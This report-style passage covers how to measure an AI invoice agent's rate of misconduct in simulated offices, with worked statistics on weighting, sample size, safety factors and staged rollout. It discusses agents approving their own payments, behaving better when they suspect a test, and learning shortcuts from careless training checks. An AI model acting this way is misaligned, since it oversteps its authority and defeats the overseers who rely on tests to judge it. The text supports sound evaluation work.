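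A test's definition of misconduct can be wrong even if the grader applies it perfectly. Summerfield and colleagues criticize a study of cheating at chess for counting unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, when some may just have been bad moves. Tests of capability can instead be too lenient. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a review in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline booking tasks. Before testing a real agent, the team should run one agent that does nothing and a scripted one that always approves its own payments. The grader should fail the first on the work and flag the second for misconduct.

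### Discarding runs in which the model suspected a test

In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search each run's private reasoning for signs of evaluation awareness, and discarded the runs that contained any. They call this "conservative rather than foolproof", since agents don't always write down their suspicions.

Discarding the runs in which the agent voices suspicion can also distort the rate. Suppose the invoice agent voices suspicion in 300 of 1,000 runs and approves its own payment in 2% of those, compared with 10% of the other 700. The rate is 7.6% across all the runs and 10% if those 300 are discarded. The 10% figure is the better forecast if suspicion made the agent behave and rarely arises at work. But, as in Anthropic's blackmail test, cautious reasoning may have produced both the suspicion and the good behaviour.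 The agent would then sometimes be just as cautious at work, so discarding those runs would make the forecast too high.

Discarding runs in which the agent is suspicious can do more damage when the team is comparing groups. If a deadline makes the agent more suspicious, the team will discard more runs from the deadline group, and the remaining runs will no longer be comparable across groups. The team should therefore report how many runs it discarded from each group. An agent that doubts that anything is real may also take more liberties, which can bias the results in the opposite direction.

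### Training on simulated offices

AI developers also use simulated workplaces to train agents. According to WOWO, a US news station, The Atlantic has reported on Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer built by the technology company Turing. Its invented employees have salaries, performance reviews, disputes and gossip. One simulated legal exercise includes more than 100 invented documents, including a death certificate. Turing's *AGI Advance* (2026) advertises training on copies of commercial sales software, with programs that check the agent's work. The start-up Plato sells simulations of accounting and other office jobs. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI labs use them to train and test agents.

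The invoice agent may therefore have practised in an office much like the one the team built. This isn't a problem if training taught the agent to match invoices to contracts, because it can use that skill at work. The test is misleading when the agent has learned something that is true of simulated offices but not of real ones. For example, in most simulated offices the task has a solution, the necessary documents are on the drive, and somebody has decided in advance what counts as success.

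Training agents in a simulated workplace could reduce or increase misbehaviour. Plato says it checks whether agents followed the rules as well as whether they finished the job. An agent trained this way may learn to follow rules everywhere, or only in offices that look like Plato's. In the second case, a similar test office would make the agent look better behaved than it is. Careless checks during training could teach it to take shortcuts. The culture of the fictional company might matter too. WOWO says staff at Cirrus Sleep often burn out and rarely take time off, so an agent trained there may have had little practice with a manager who is away. None of these reports measures any such effect.

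The team can ask the developer which environments it used for training, but may not get an answer. A better check is to test the agent in a second, private office with different software, folder names and habits. If the agent scores 80% in the familiar kind of office and 60% in the private one, it may have benefited from training in similar offices, or the private office may just be harder. The team can help distinguish these by testing an older model that wasn't trained in such offices. If the older model scores about the same in both, training is a likely explanation for the newer model's gap.

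### From test rates to a rate at work

Even an accurate test gives the wrong overall rate if it contains the wrong mix of tasks. Suppose the team runs equal numbers of three types of task and finds the following rates of misbehaviour. Each type's share of the company's work is taken from company records.

| Type of task | Misbehaviour in the test | Share of tasks at work | Contribution to the overall rate |
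|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.1% | 95% | 0.095% |
| Deadline | 2% | 4.5% | 0.090% |
| Blocked approval | 20% | 0.5% | 0.100% |

The plain average of the misbehaviour rates across task types is 7.4%. Weighting each type by its share of tasks at work lowers the average to 0.29%, which is about 57 cases in a year with 20,000 tasks instead of nearly 1,500. The weighted average is R = Σ wₖrₖ, where wₖ is the share of type k at work and rₖ is its misbehaviour rate.

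The formula assumes that the rate within each type is the same at work as in the test. This would be false if, say, the test deadlines were all an hour away and most real ones were a week away. The team could then split the type in two, if its records show how common each kind is. The weights can also be wrong. If blocked approvals make up 1% of the work instead of 0.5%, with fewer routine tasks, the overall rate rises to 0.38%.

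Weighting can also change which supplier's agent looks better. Suppose a second agent misbehaves in 0.3% of routine tasks, 1% of deadline tasks and 5% of blocked approvals. Its plain average of 2.1% is far lower than the first agent's 7.4%, but at work it would misbehave more often than the first, in about 0.36% of tasks. The formula treats every case as equally serious, so the company might still prefer the second agent if misbehaviour does much more harm in blocked approvals than in routine tasks.

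### How many runs are enough

If the agent never approves its own payment in 300 runs, the true rate at which it does so could still be close to 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no cases in 300 independent runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After n independent runs with no cases, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is approximately 3/n, so the team needs about 3,000 such runs to lower the limit to 0.1%.

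In the weighted example, the routine tasks cause most of the uncertainty. With 1,000 runs of each type, the team would expect one case of misbehaviour among the routine tasks. One case in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.56%, which would raise the overall rate from 0.29% to 0.72%. If the team mainly wants a precise overall rate, it should use nearly four-fifths of its runs on routine tasks.

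These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but runs of the same scenario aren't independent evidence about the office as a whole, because they share the same invoice, manager and error messages. If the software shows a stern warning beside the approval button, all 300 runs may be clean because of that warning, and another scenario could give a very different result. In Lim and Neo's audits of real programming sessions, the behaviour differed far more between scenarios than between models.

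Suppose the 300 clean runs came from ten scenarios with 30 runs each. If the scenario completely determines what the agent does, the team has only ten observations, and up to 26% of such scenarios could still produce misbehaviour. The effective number of runs is usually somewhere between 10 and 300. Statisticians estimate it as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how similar runs of the same scenario are, from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.2, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 44 independent runs, so the misbehaviour rate could still be as high as roughly 7%. Adding new scenarios is therefore usually more informative than repeating the old ones.

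*Propensity Inference* partly deals with this by estimating a separate starting rate for each combination of model and environment, so the effect of an unusually provocative environment isn't attributed to a deadline. But when the study pools environments, it assumes that a feature such as a deadline has the same effect in all of them, so its error ranges may be too narrow for predicting behavior in a new office.

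### Rerunning a sample with real applications

Suppose the agent approves its own payment in 30 of 200 runs (15%) with simple imitation tools, and in 18 of 200 (9%) with the company's real applications on a private server. The standard error of the 6-point difference is √(0.15 × 0.85/200 + 0.09 × 0.91/200), or 3.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 12.3 points.

The interval just includes zero, so the tools may make no difference, but the simple tools could equally be inflating the rate by 12 points. If the true gap is 6 points, a study of this size would detect it less than half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the team needs about 460 runs in each setting.

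The calculation again treats the runs as independent. If the team used the same ten scenarios in both settings, it should calculate the difference for each scenario and measure how much the ten differences vary. If their standard deviation were 12 points, for example, the interval would run from about −3 to 15. Using the same scenarios still helps, because a scenario that is provocative in both settings affects both rates but has little effect on the difference between them.

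Both sets of runs should take place at the same time. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, a gap of 8.3 percentage points between two groups shrank to 0.2 points when the researchers measured both in one session. A drift that large between sessions could produce our entire 6-point difference.

### Remaining differences and safety factors

Some differences from the real workplace will remain after the rerun. The team might report that the bank is still a replica, that the manager's delays come from only three months of chat records, and that the agent suspected a test in 12% of runs. For each difference, the team should say which way it probably skews the results and whether anyone has tested this. A reader can then see that an untested replica of the bank matters little for self-approvals but a great deal for double payments.

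The company may want to allow for these differences by multiplying the measured rate by a safety factor, as engineers do for loads they can't predict exactly. Suppose it will accept misbehaviour in up to 1% of tasks. The measured rate of 0.29% becomes 0.86% with a factor of 3, so the agent passes, but 2.9% with a factor of 10, so it fails. There is very little evidence to guide the choice of factor.

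OpenAI's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and in one case by a factor of 21, but they concerned chat replies, not accounts work. *Measurement Without Validity* doesn't supply a factor for correcting the measured rate either. Its model, which the paper presents as a heuristic and not a theorem, multiplies the validity that survives at each stage of a test, so losses of 30%, 20% and 25% leave 42%. A 58% loss of validity doesn't show whether the measured rate is too low, or by how much.

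Multiplying by a factor doesn't help when the test produced no misbehaviour, because ten times zero is still zero. The company should instead apply the factor to the upper limit on the rate, such as 1% after 300 clean runs. A factor also can't make up for a missing feature. If the replica blocks self-approvals and the real software allows them, no multiple of the test result can be used to estimate self-approvals at work. The best-supported factor would come from the company's own records, by comparing earlier simulated rates with what its agents later did, but few companies are likely to have enough of these comparisons yet.

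Without them, a company can limit how much depends on the factor. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm, and combining several kinds of evidence. The invoice agent could begin by preparing payments for a person to release, then pay small invoices by itself, and take on larger ones only if its record stays good. But while a person releases every payment, the agent can't complete a self-approval, so a clean record may only mean that it had no opportunity. The company should log blocked attempts from the first day and treat the first stage without the human check as a new test.
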